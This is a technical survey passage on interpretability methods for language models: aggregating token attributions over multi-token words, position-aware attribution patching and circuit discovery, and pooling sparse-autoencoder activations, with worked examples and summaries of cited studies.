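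The right-hand side shows that this share depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Each log-probability is a sum over the word's tokens, so the two words can have different numbers of tokens. For English-to-French translation, maps made with the subtraction score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for maps made with the share. Masking the 5% of the recording that the share ranked highest switched over 70% of feminine forms to masculine in cases where the model still produced one of the two forms.

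The Italian words for "student" show the effect of the boundary correction. The tokenizer keeps the masculine "studente" whole and splits the feminine "studentessa" into "studente" and "ssa". In one sentence, the model chose "studentessa", yet the product of token probabilities was 0.899 for the feminine and 0.908 for the masculine. Without the correction, the longer word can never score higher, because its score is the probability of "studente" multiplied by the probability that "ssa" follows. Almost all of the 0.908 came from cases where "ssa" followed. The correction reduced the masculine form's probability to 0.004.

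Such reversals were rare, with fewer than ten in the whole dataset. On average, the plain product and the corrected probability identified the relevant parts of the recording about equally well. In French, averaging log-probabilities was significantly worse at finding the parts that switched the gender. The correction is still worth making for individual examples, especially when one word begins with the other, but it is unlikely to change an average over many words.

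### Multi-token targets in HETA and TokenShapley

Adding up scores over output tokens doesn't always produce an explanation of the word's log-probability. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, mainly explain the first token of an answer. For longer answers, they define the target as the joint log-probability and add up their scores over its $K$ tokens:

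$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_i^{(k)}\big(\beta S_i^{(k)} + \gamma I_i^{(k)}\big).$$

For each output token $k$, $M$ is prompt token $i$'s share of the attention-based influence on that prediction, $S$ measures sensitivity using second derivatives, and $I$ is the change in the whole next-token distribution when token $i$ is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5. The sum over output tokens is a reasonable definition of influence on the answer, but it doesn't follow from the chain rule as the sum of integrated gradients does, because $S$ and $I$ aren't linear in the log-probability. Since none of the three quantities can be negative, the sum can't show whether a prompt token supported or opposed the word. It also tends to grow with the number of output tokens, so scores for one-token and three-token answers aren't comparable.

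Pramanik and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.81 for this version in a test on multi-token spans, against 0.63 for the best competing method. They don't compare this version with scores for the first token alone, so the test doesn't show how much the later tokens contributed.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, can rely on linearity, but for a different quantity. Their method stores every token of a source text with a vector for the words before it. To explain an output token, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the vector for the output so far and predicts the next token by a vote among their tokens. A source token gets credit when adding it makes the vote produce the correct token. Because these credits are Shapley values, Xiao and colleagues can add them over the tokens of an answer. They also add them over the tokens of a source passage.

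The total depends on how many output tokens the vote gets right, not on the model's probability for the answer. In TokenShapley's vote, a correct "onia" therefore counts as much as a correct "Catal", so a name can gain credit by having more tokens. In a log-probability score, "onia" adds almost nothing if it is nearly certain after "Catal" whatever the source says. On the QuoteSum dataset, TokenShapley picked the right source passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a method based on similar internal vectors. However, finding the right passage is easier than dividing credit among words, and a passage that contains the whole name would usually be picked under either way of counting.

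## Attribution patching when words occupy several positions

The methods covered so far relate the words of a prompt to an output but don't show which parts of the model connect them. Attribution patching does this by scoring each component at every position. Most automatic methods, however, then add up each component's scores over the whole prompt.

### Where positions enter the formula

Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying an activation from a second prompt into the run on the original prompt. At each position, it multiplies the change in each entry of the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that entry, then adds the products. For example, if an activation has two entries that change by 0.2 and −0.1, and the gradients are 3 and 1, the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

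Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. An edge is the connection through which a later component $v$ reads the output of an earlier component $u$. Since $v$'s input is the sum of what the earlier components have written, the gradient for any edge into $v$ equals the gradient for $v$'s whole input, and one backward pass supplies them all. The score of an edge at position $t$ is

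$$\hat g_t(u \to v) = \big(z'_{u,t} - z_{u,t}\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{v,t}} ,$$

where $z_{u,t}$ is $u$'s output on the original prompt, $z'_{u,t}$ is its output on the second prompt, $x_{v,t}$ is $v$'s input and $L$ is the measure of the output. The usual score for the whole edge is

$$\hat g(u \to v) = \sum_t \hat g_t(u \to v).$$

Researchers use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of edges that performs a task almost as well as the full model.

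The formula sums over the entries of the activation vector, but also summing over positions is optional. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) left out the sum over positions to keep a separate score for each position, then averaged each score over the examples.

The sign of a patching score can confuse readers used to input attribution. With integrated gradients, a token that supports the output gets a positive score. A patching score estimates the effect of replacing an activation, so a component that supports the original answer usually gets a negative score.

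The estimates are also rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with real activation patching on a task involving Python docstrings. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice the real effects. The extra outliers they examined all involved edges that start at the embeddings, where the pieces of a word enter the model separately. But Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can also miss important components altogether. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives one reason: the output can be locally flat around the original prompt, so the gradient is small even though a full replacement would matter. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

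### Why the prompts must match token by token

The formula subtracts two activations at the same position, which makes sense only if that position plays the same role in both prompts. For example, the first prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the second might replace "Mary" with "Priyanka", which the tokenizer splits into "Pri" and "yanka" (an invented split).

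| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Mary | went | to | the | store | … | to |
| Second prompt | Pri | yanka | went | to | the | … | bag |

From position 5 onwards, every score mixes the effect of the new name with the difference between unrelated words. The problem is worst at the last position, because the model makes its prediction there. The original prompt ends at position 14 with "to", but the second prompt has "bag" at that position and ends one token later. Software may stop with an error when the lengths differ, but if it pads the shorter prompt, it can return a full set of meaningless scores. Padding on the left aligns the ends of the prompts but misaligns everything before the name instead.

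This requirement influenced which model Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning, partly because reasoning text would have shifted the token positions.

The simplest solution is to pair names that have the same number of pieces. Even then, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignored a piece. Information flows only forwards, so the two runs are identical until the first token that differs, and every score before that point is exactly zero. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for the 17 positions that their paired prompts had in common. If one prompt has "fo|lder" where the other has "fo|od", every component scores zero at "fo", however much the model relies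 on it.

Another option is to use only one prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores neurons at chosen token positions with a related method, multiplying each neuron's activation by a gradient. There is no second prompt to align, so names can span any number of tokens. But this method compares each activation with zero instead of with its value for another name, so the scores no longer isolate what distinguishes "Mary" from "Priyanka".

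### What single-token words leave out

Many studies avoid the alignment problem by using only words that are single tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did this for the names in their prompts, and acknowledge that it may have affected their results. They looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass information between tokens for Mamba to complete a sentence with the right name. The first layer was missing from 82% of these sets. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer helps combine the tokens of a split word. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that Mamba may be able to do this too, but not need to when names are single tokens.

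Circuits for transformers probably have the same gap. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of an early attention layer between runs, the effect was large for split words and small for ordinary two-word sequences. A circuit found with "Mary" and "John" could therefore omit the components that combine the pieces of "Catalonia" and still pass every test on single-token names.

Single-token words are also common, but this may matter less. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They built separate circuits from rare and frequent tokens. The circuits contained different edges, but each worked on the other's tokens, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that frequency alone doesn't change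 how a model copies a token, though the study didn't include split words.

Tokenization can determine which models a researcher can study. In one common task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) report in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that GPT-2 small gives a valid answer every time. Llama-3-8B scored 0% because its tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. It was presumably never trained on a two-digit token followed by another two digits, and it produced whitespace instead. The researchers had to leave Llama-3 out of that experiment.

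### Cancellation and overestimation

Summing over positions can rank components in a misleading way even when the prompts match perfectly. The table shows four components with invented scores.

| Component | Scores | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.9 and −0.8 at two positions | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Y | +0.05 at each of eight positions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
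| Z | +0.12 at each of ten positions | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| W | +0.9 at one position | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The signed sum ranks Y above X, although X has a much larger effect at both of its positions. X's two effects have opposite signs, so they cancel when added. The absolute sum ranks X above Y, but both sums rank Z above W even though Z has little effect at any one position, which Haklay and colleagues call overestimation. Only the maximum ranks W above Z.

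The signed sums behind these rankings correctly predict the effect of replacing a feature's activation at every position at once, if the linear estimate holds. Replacing X at both positions would change the output by about 0.1, and replacing Z everywhere would change it more than replacing W. The sums mislead when a reader takes X's score to mean that the model hardly uses X, or Z's score to mean that Z is important to some particular word.

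Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation and overestimation change edge rankings in practice. They scored all the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary with the right name. To measure cancellation, they compared a ranking by absolute scores, summed over positions and examples, with one that added the signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, so about one edge in six on one list was missing from the other. To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by absolute sums with one based on each edge's largest absolute score in each example, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%.

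As a control, applying the same rule to different subsets of the data produced lists that differed by only 3.9% and 3.6%. The choice of rule changed the ranking far more than a new sample of prompts did. Among the top 10% of edges, the differences between rules were smaller, at 12.1% and 12.4%, but still well above the controls. These results don't show which ranking is better, because that requires testing the circuits each one produces.

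Cancellation was milder in the copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues split their scores by position in five open models from the Pythia family and found that 7–13% of the total absolute score cancelled when they summed the signed scores. The position where the model makes its prediction held 64–74% of that total, which left less to cancel elsewhere. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Haklay and colleagues, who counted edges that dropped off a list.

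An analyst can calculate the same kind of ratio for a single edge:

$$r = \frac{\big|\sum_t \hat g_t\big|}{\sum_t \big|\hat g_t\big|}.$$

$r$ is 1 for Y, Z and W, but 0.06 for X. A high average $r$ across a model doesn't rule out a low $r$ for individual edges like X.

The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters. *Beyond Patching* describes a common way to score a whole component, which is to add up the absolute scores of its edges. If each edge's score is already a signed sum over positions, taking its absolute value can't recover the positive and negative scores that canceled in that sum.

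### Edges between positions

The formula above covers only edges within one position, so it can't show how a model combines the pieces of a word, even when the scores are kept separate at each position. Haklay and colleagues therefore extended the method to attention edges, which cross positions, and named the result position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP).

An attention head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of value vectors from that position and earlier ones:

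$$z_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} \alpha_{t,t'}\, v_{t'} .$$

Here $v_{t'}$ is the information on offer at position $t'$, $\alpha_{t,t'}$ is how much attention $t$ pays to it, and $W_O$ is a weight matrix. Replacing the value vector at one earlier position leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the score of that edge is

$$\hat g(t' \to t) = \alpha_{t,t'} \big(W_O (v'_{t'} - v_{t'})\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}.$$

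PEAP also scores the key at $t'$ and the query at $t$, the two vectors that determine the attention weights. Replacing either can change several weights, so it recalculates the head's output exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

In "unbelievably", the value edge from "un" to "vably" estimates how much the output depended on what the attention head copied from the first piece to the last. The key edge estimates how much the output depended on the head attending from "vably" to "un". Neither a single score for the whole head nor one score per piece can separate these two effects.

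This detail makes the graph very large, with an average of about 593,000 edges per prompt for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object task. Haklay and colleagues build a circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score that connects to the circuit so far. They then remove any part with no path back to the embeddings. Taking only the highest-scoring edges often leaves gaps between the input and the output.

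They first tested PEAP on the year-completion task, using 500 examples to find the circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. One of their measures, hard faithfulness, is the share of examples on which the circuit predicts the same token as the full model. Circuits that specify positions had similar faithfulness to ordinary ones but used orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. The smaller circuit is still more useful for finding where a component acts, since only it identifies the positions.

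### Schemas for words of different lengths

Each prompt in the year-completion task has the same number of tokens, with the same role at each position, so Haklay and colleagues could average the scores position by position. In other data, position 2 may be "war" in one example and the start of "Black Plague" in another. To handle this, they use a schema, a list of roles that divides every prompt into spans. "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject role, and the method treats each as a single position.

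To score an edge between two roles, the method adds up the scores between all the tokens in the two spans and averages over the dataset $D$:

$$g(S_1 \to S_2) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{i \in S_1,\ j \in S_2} \hat g_x(i \to j).$$

A schema's spans have to cover the whole prompt and come in the same order every time, so prompts that mention the indirect object before the subject need a different schema from prompts that mention it second. One schema could cover both if a single span held the two names, but that would mix the scores of the names the task is supposed to distinguish. Paired prompts still have to be matched, because the schema lines up different examples with each other, while the formula subtracts activations at the same position within each pair.

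Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write others. In one version, they also told Claude which tokens had high input-attribution scores in the model under study. In the best of three runs for each setting, more than 92% of examples fitted the schema, while in the weakest run only 48% did. Claude's span labels in the best runs agreed with a person's for 82–100% of spans.

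The year task shows why the input scores helped. Without them, the language model put all four digits of the start year into one span, but with them it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the hand-written schema did. The circuit from the single span was less faithful than the one from the split spans at small sizes, but more faithful at larger ones. The split matters because "17" gives the century and "41" sets the minimum for the answer, and merging the pieces of a word is a poor choice when they have different roles.

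Circuits based on schemas achieved high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. This held in GPT-2 small for the year and indirect-object tasks, and in Llama-3-8B for the indirect-object task and Winobias, a set of sentences that test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about professions. With the input scores, automatic schemas did about as well as hand-written ones. For Winobias, the researchers selected examples on which the full model gave the stereotyped answer, but some small circuits often gave the correct one, probably because the same components influence both answers.

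These experiments provide good evidence for keeping positions separate but little about split words. The key names in the indirect-object task and the professions in Winobias are single tokens, and the events in the year task all have the same number of tokens. The spans that vary in length are mostly phrases, such as "had too many of them".

When a word is split into pieces, summing scores within its span can reintroduce cancellation. If component X scores +0.9 at "un" and −0.8 at "vably", a schema that treats "unbelievably" as one span gives X a score of 0.1, the same as the sum over the whole prompt. Scores can also cancel when the method averages over examples. Calculating the ratio $r$ over the word's pieces in each example, before averaging, reveals cancellation within the word without confusing it with cancellation across examples.

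A head has $n(n+1)/2$ value edges within a word of $n$ pieces, counting those from a piece to itself, which gives 6 for "unbelievably" in Llama-3 and 21 for "UNBELIEVABLY". If the edges have similar scores, the capitalized word gets a much higher total, and a circuit that includes this one schema edge has to keep all 21 edges for that word.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, sums signed scores over positions to keep its graphs readable, but warns that a feature can help at one position and hurt at another. It stores each total with a map of where the feature was active. The map doesn't show whether the feature's effect at each position was positive or negative, so the signed score at each position is worth storing too.

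### When the information is not at the word

A score at a word's own positions can miss the word's contribution if the model has already moved the information elsewhere. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a clear case in a 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. One of their prompts begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office". In the next sentence, two of the friends give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the third friend, Lucas, as the recipient.

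Layer 39 of this model shifts information about each name one position forward before using it. The researchers tested this by editing the layer's internal input at the position after a name, subtracting that name's average activation and adding another name's. The model then preferred the intended name more than 95% of the time. A high score at the comma after "Isaac" can therefore reflect information about Isaac, which is missed if only the scores at the name's own tokens are summed. In a brief check of names with several tokens, the signal appeared after the first token, still inside the name. This is weaker evidence because the check measured similarity between vectors and didn't change the computation.

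The circuit found with position-by-position scores also included edges that hardly mattered. Removing all its connections out of layer 39 at positions other than the last lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. An edge's inclusion in such a circuit is a reason to test it by intervention, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* treats its attribution scores this way.

The opposite mistake is to examine positions one at a time and miss an effect that involves several. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked their model whether a goal was short-term or long-term. One prompt in a pair might mention cooking a warm dinner for the family, and the other might mention becoming a top chef in the city. All prompts had 34 tokens. They used real activation patching on 160 pairs, first at single positions, focusing on the last, and then at all 34 positions together.

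Attention in layer 18 didn't stand out when Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched single positions, but it became one of the four most important attention layers when they patched all positions together. They suggest that layer 18 makes small contributions at several positions that add up to a large one. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 also became prominent only when they patched all positions together.

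Redundancy could produce the same pattern. If the model can read the goal from either of two positions, the answer changes only when both activations are replaced, as with "Catal" and "onia" in removal tests. Real patching can detect this, but attribution patching can't, because its total for all positions is by definition the sum of its single-position scores. Comparing the sum of the real single-position effects with the joint effect would help distinguish the two explanations. If the sum is much smaller, the positions are at least partly redundant.

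Patching all positions together can also exaggerate a component's importance. The first layer scored very high in this experiment, but only because copying its output at all positions largely replaces one goal with the other before the model has processed it. The experiment's conclusions exclude that layer.

### Positions, spans or a total

Scores for each position are the right choice for claims about what happens inside a word, such as how a head moves information from "un" to "vably", or whether a prefix and its root have opposite effects. The scores should appear next to the actual tokens, including the token after the word. The most important edges also need to be tested with real patching.

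A score for the whole span suits claims about a word's role across many prompts, particularly when the word is one piece in some prompts and three in others. The score should be reported with the absolute sum and the number of pieces. Pieces that play separate roles, such as the digits of a year, should be treated as separate spans. Patching all of a word's pieces together in one run is the most direct way to measure the word's effect at a given layer. This avoids both the linear approximation and the choice of aggregation rule, but it misses information that has already moved to later positions.

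A component's total attribution over all positions estimates what would happen if its activation changed everywhere. This is enough to decide which heads to study further, provided the analyst also checks the absolute sum to avoid discarding components whose positive and negative attributions cancel. The total can't show that a head responds to a particular word. Anyone with only published totals will usually have to rerun the attribution and keep the value at each position to show this.

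## Pooling sparse-autoencoder activations over pieces

Attribution patching estimates how much a component matters at each position, while sparse autoencoders are used to study what the model represents there. Both give results per token. To say that a word or a text activates a latent, an analyst has to combine the latent's activations over several positions, which is usually called pooling.

### What a highlighted fragment means

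Suppose a latent for Llama-3 responds to the meaning of "unbelievably". Models mostly combine a word's pieces at the last one, so this latent will often be active only at "vably", and not at "un" or "belie". A display that shades tokens by activation then highlights only "vably", and a reader could easily conclude that the latent detects a word ending. This pattern of firing only at the last piece is inferred from experiments on activation vectors, and it is unclear how often latents follow it.

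Some latents do respond to fragments. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes one that fires on "gu" at the start of unrelated words, including "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Neuronpedia, an online directory of latents, correctly labels it "Gu followed by letters or syllables". The other words that activate a latent help to show whether it responds to a fragment or to the meaning of the whole word. A latent for the meaning of "unbelievably" should also respond to "incredibly", however the tokenizer splits it, whereas a latent for the fragment "vably" should respond to unrelated words that contain it.

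A bare list of top-activating tokens makes this check difficult. If a latent responds to several rare words with similar meanings, the list may consist of their endings, which have nothing visible in common. Showing the surrounding text helps, provided there is enough of it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a display that shows the top token with a few neighbours, and the five PhD students who tried it often asked to see the whole text. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that a snippet copied into the tool's test box may not reproduce the original activations, because these can depend on tokens outside the snippet. The effect could be severe for a split word, since "vably" without "un" and "belie" is a different input.

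### Labels written from fragments

Most latents get their labels from a language model that reads their top examples, so the way a pipeline marks those examples affects the label. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) crop each example to a short snippet centred on the most active token and bracket every token whose activation exceeds 10% of the latent's highest value anywhere in the corpus. If that highest value is 6, the threshold is 0.6, so a token "belie" with an activation of 0.5 gets no brackets and only "vably" is marked. The snippet still contains the whole word, so the labelling model may write a sensible label, but the brackets emphasise the ending.

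Testing the label may not catch the mistake. Dugan and colleagues give the model that wrote the label 50 documents, have it predict from the label how strongly each one activates the latent, and correlate the predictions with the true ranking. They point out that if a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the corpus, a label that mentions only "Tom" gets a perfect score. Similarly, if "vably" occurs almost only in "unbelievably", the labels "the ending vably" and "the word unbelievably" predict the same documents.

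Such labels seem to be common. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half the patterns matched the activations almost perfectly, and the rest matched too much text, to varying degrees. They didn't examine split words separately, but a label that names a fragment would also match too much text whenever the fragment occurs in other words.

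### Four pooling rules

Let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of latent $j$ at position $i$, and let $B$ be the positions to be combined, either the pieces of one word or all the tokens of a text. The four common rules are

$$\text{sum}_j = \sum_{i \in B} z_{ij}, \qquad \text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} z_{ij}, \qquad \text{max}_j = \max_{i \in B} z_{ij}, \qquad \text{last}_j = z_{\ell j},$$

where $\ell$ is the last position in $B$. Each rule treats every latent separately, so the maximum for one latent may come from "belie" and the maximum for another from "vably".

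The usual types of SAE produce no negative activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) describes three: a ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero, a TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest values at each position, and a JumpReLU encoder sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Activations therefore cannot cancel when summed over pieces, and the signed maximum is the same as the plain maximum. Summing also lacks the justification it has with integrated gradients, because activations are not shares of the model's output and so have no total to preserve.

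Suppose a text of 13 tokens begins with "unbelievably", which is split into three pieces. One latent, for the word's meaning, has activations of 0, 0 and 6 on those pieces and 0 on the remaining ten tokens. Another, for an informal tone, has an activation of 1 on each of those ten tokens.

| Rule | Word latent, over the word | Word latent, over the text | Tone latent, over its ten tokens | Tone latent, over the text |
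|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Last position | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of active positions | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Over all 13 tokens of the text, the sum and the mean rank the tone latent first, while the maximum ranks the word latent first. Reading only the last position misses the word latent entirely. If each latent is averaged over only its own stretch of text, the mean also ranks the word latent first, so a report of mean activations should state which tokens the mean covers.

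The split itself also affects some rules more than others. If "unbelievably" were a single token with an activation of 6, its mean would be 6 instead of 2, while the other three rules would give the same results. For a latent that is active on every piece, such as one for English text, only the sum depends on the split. If the activation is 6 on each piece, the sum is 18 for three pieces and 6 for a single token.

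The maximum gives 6 in all these cases, but it also picks up latents that a fragment activates by accident. If "belie", which means to misrepresent, activates a latent for deception before the model has combined the pieces into a word, the maximum assigns deception to "unbelievably". Using only the last piece's activations excludes that latent unless it is still active there, but it also misses latents that fire early and then stop, as might happen with a name that the model recognizes before its final piece.

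To get one result for a whole text, the analyst can also pool in two steps, first over the pieces of each word and then over the words. *PoolBench* (2026), which compares 19 rules for pooling a model's activation vectors, includes one that keeps the final piece of each word and averages over the words. This gives every word the same weight, however many pieces it has. For a plain sum or maximum, pooling in two steps gives the same result as pooling all the tokens at once.

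### Pooling before or after the encoder

An analyst can encode every token and pool the latents, or pool the activation vectors and encode the result once. The second way is cheaper, but the two don't give the same answer, because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose a latent's activation is

$$z = \max(0,\; w^\top h - 3),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ holds the latent's encoder weights. If $w^\top h$ is 0, 0 and 9 at the three pieces of "unbelievably", the activations are 0, 0 and 6, and their mean is 2. Averaging the vectors first gives a $w^\top h$ of 3, so the latent's activation is exactly 0, and the latent for the word has disappeared.

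With a ReLU encoder, averaging before encoding can only lower a latent's value or leave it unchanged. With a TopK encoder, it can also raise the value. A latent that narrowly misses the top $k$ at every position may make the top $k$ for the averaged vector, so the analyst reports a latent that no token activated. Taking entry-by-entry maxima is riskier than averaging because it can produce a vector unlike any that the SAE saw in training. The last-position rule avoids the problem because it encodes a single real vector.

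Two experiments outside SAE text analysis show how much the order of pooling and feature extraction can matter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses a small neural network to detect false statements by language models, and applies it either before or after pooling. Applying the network to each token before pooling raised AUC by 0.7 to 5.7 points for max pooling and changed it by at most 0.2 points for mean pooling. Max pooling did worse than mean pooling on raw activation vectors in nine of twelve settings, but better in all twelve once the network had extracted features from each token. This makes sense because a single entry of an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own, so neither does its maximum across tokens. However, the network was trained for this task, whereas an SAE is usually trained on single tokens and then left unchanged, so the figures may not carry over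 to SAEs.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports a much larger gap, though most of it may come from replacing the model's activations with an average, which removes the differences between tokens. The robot completed its task in 314 of 480 trials when SAE reconstructions of each token replaced the activations, and in 13 when a reconstruction of the averaged vector replaced them. In three other models, adding the SAE's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them raised success with averaging from 0–3.3% to 73.3–100%. The experiment shows that an average can't stand in for the separate tokens, but it doesn't show whether the average's latents describe the text correctly.

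The SAE can also be trained on pooled vectors, so that the inputs it encodes match those it was trained on. According to *Latent Terms*, an earlier search system called CL-SR did this and was substantially worse at retrieving documents than the model it was built on. The latents of such an SAE also have no per-token activations, so they can't be traced to individual words.

### Sums in classifiers and search

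In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used latents from three Gemma 2 models to classify texts, mostly for safety problems such as toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They encoded every token and summed each latent over the text. In one variant, they set all but the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token to zero before summing. In another, they converted each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicted the label.

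Keeping only the top latents worked better with 50 than with 20, and in some settings it slightly outperformed the full sum converted to ones and zeros. Gallifant and colleagues still used the converted full sum as their default, because the margin was small and selecting the top latents takes extra computation. Their SAEs have roughly 100 active latents per token, so the improvement from 20 to 50 suggests that the weaker latents carry useful information. In the 13-token example, the tone latent could fall outside the top 20 at every position, and its sum would then drop from 10 to 0.

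Gallifant and colleagues call their selection of top latents "max pooling". The term can be confusing because their selection compares different latents at one token, whereas the maximum defined above compares one latent's activations at different tokens. They didn't test that maximum or the mean.

Classifiers trained on SAE latents often outperformed a classifier trained on the model's own activation vectors. However, the latents were pooled over the whole text, while the activation vectors came only from the last token, so some of the advantage may come from pooling rather than from the SAE. On multilingual toxicity detection with the base 9-billion-parameter model, the advantage was very small in the best case, with F1 scores of 0.794 for latents and 0.792 for activation vectors.

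The effect of the cutoff of 1 also depends on how large an SAE's activations are. A latent at 0.4 on each of three pieces sums to 1.2 and counts as present, but the same latent at 0.4 on a one-token word does not. In one of the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3, no threshold is below about 201, so a single active token always exceeds 1. Summing and then applying the cutoff therefore gives the same result as checking whether any token activates the latent, which is the rule Kerrigan and colleagues use to decide whether a text counts as an example.

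*Latent Terms*, which uses latents as search terms, compared summing each latent's activations over a document with taking their maximum. The maximum gave consistently but only slightly worse results. The paper attributes this to the maximum discarding repeated weak activations, which add up to useful evidence about what a document covers.

The sum's usual weakness is that it grows with length, but here the scoring formula limits this. *Latent Terms* takes the square root $w$ of each sum and puts it into BM25, a classic search formula, in which a latent that appears in both the query and the document contributes in proportion to

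$$\text{IDF} \cdot \frac{w\,(k_1 + 1)}{w + k_1 K}.$$

IDF is larger for latents that activate in fewer documents, $K$ grows with the document's length, and $k_1$ controls how quickly further activation stops adding to the score. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length ($K = 1$), the word latent's sum of 6 becomes 1.48 before the IDF weight and the tone latent's sum of 10 becomes 1.59, which shrinks the tone latent's lead from 67% to 8%. An informal tone is also likely to appear in more documents than one rare word, so IDF would probably put the word latent ahead. The finding therefore favours a sum with these corrections, and a raw sum might do worse.

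### When the maximum or the last token works better

To detect AI-written text, Dugan and colleagues took SAE latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, kept each latent's highest activation in the document, and trained a logistic regression on these maximums. With off-the-shelf SAEs, the detector reached an AUC of 94.2 on one test set that differed from its training data, compared with 85.6 for a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task. The maximum worked well here, but they didn't try other pooling rules, so it may not be the best choice.

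It does suit the latents that their detectors relied on, many of which fire on only one or two tokens. One fires on double colons after bold section headings. In a collection of peer reviews, it was active in 11 reviews by people and 54,293 by GPT-4o. A single activation is strong evidence that GPT-4o wrote the review, but averaging over a long review would shrink that activation almost to zero.

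Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, reached a different conclusion about the maximum, finding that only activations at the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. The study compared 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters. For each pair of sentences, Karne computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. At the last token, the average overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. With the maximum, the overlap was close to 1 for both related and unrelated sentences, and with the mean it varied erratically from layer to layer.

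Karne very probably pooled the activation vectors before encoding them, so the result is best read as a warning about the order of those steps rather than as strong evidence against pooling latents by maximum. The overlap counts a latent as active if its value is above zero. Since activations are never negative, a latent's mean and maximum over the same tokens are either both zero or both positive, and pooling after encoding would have given identical overlaps for the two rules. Pooling first would also explain the values near 1, because vectors made of maxima are unnatural inputs and the SAE may activate much the same latents for all of them.

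Two smaller comparisons also tested the last token. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses latents to choose training examples for a language model. Choosing by the last token led to a score of 2.24% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 1.96% for the mean and 1.45% for the reference model. That lead is too small to be strong evidence for the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) pooled activation vectors to measure how much a text concerns environmental, social or governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two. The paper suggests this is because those two tasks were harder and depended on a few strong signals.

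### Why the results are compatible

These studies use the pooled value for different purposes. In search, it should reflect how much of a document concerns a topic, so repeated activations should count. Andrylie and colleagues go further and identify a text's language by counting, over all tokens and layers, how often latents specific to each language are active. Counting suits this task because nearly every token is evidence of the language. Their method performed comparably to fastText, a standard tool for language identification. Detecting telltale formatting only requires determining whether it occurs, so the maximum is enough.

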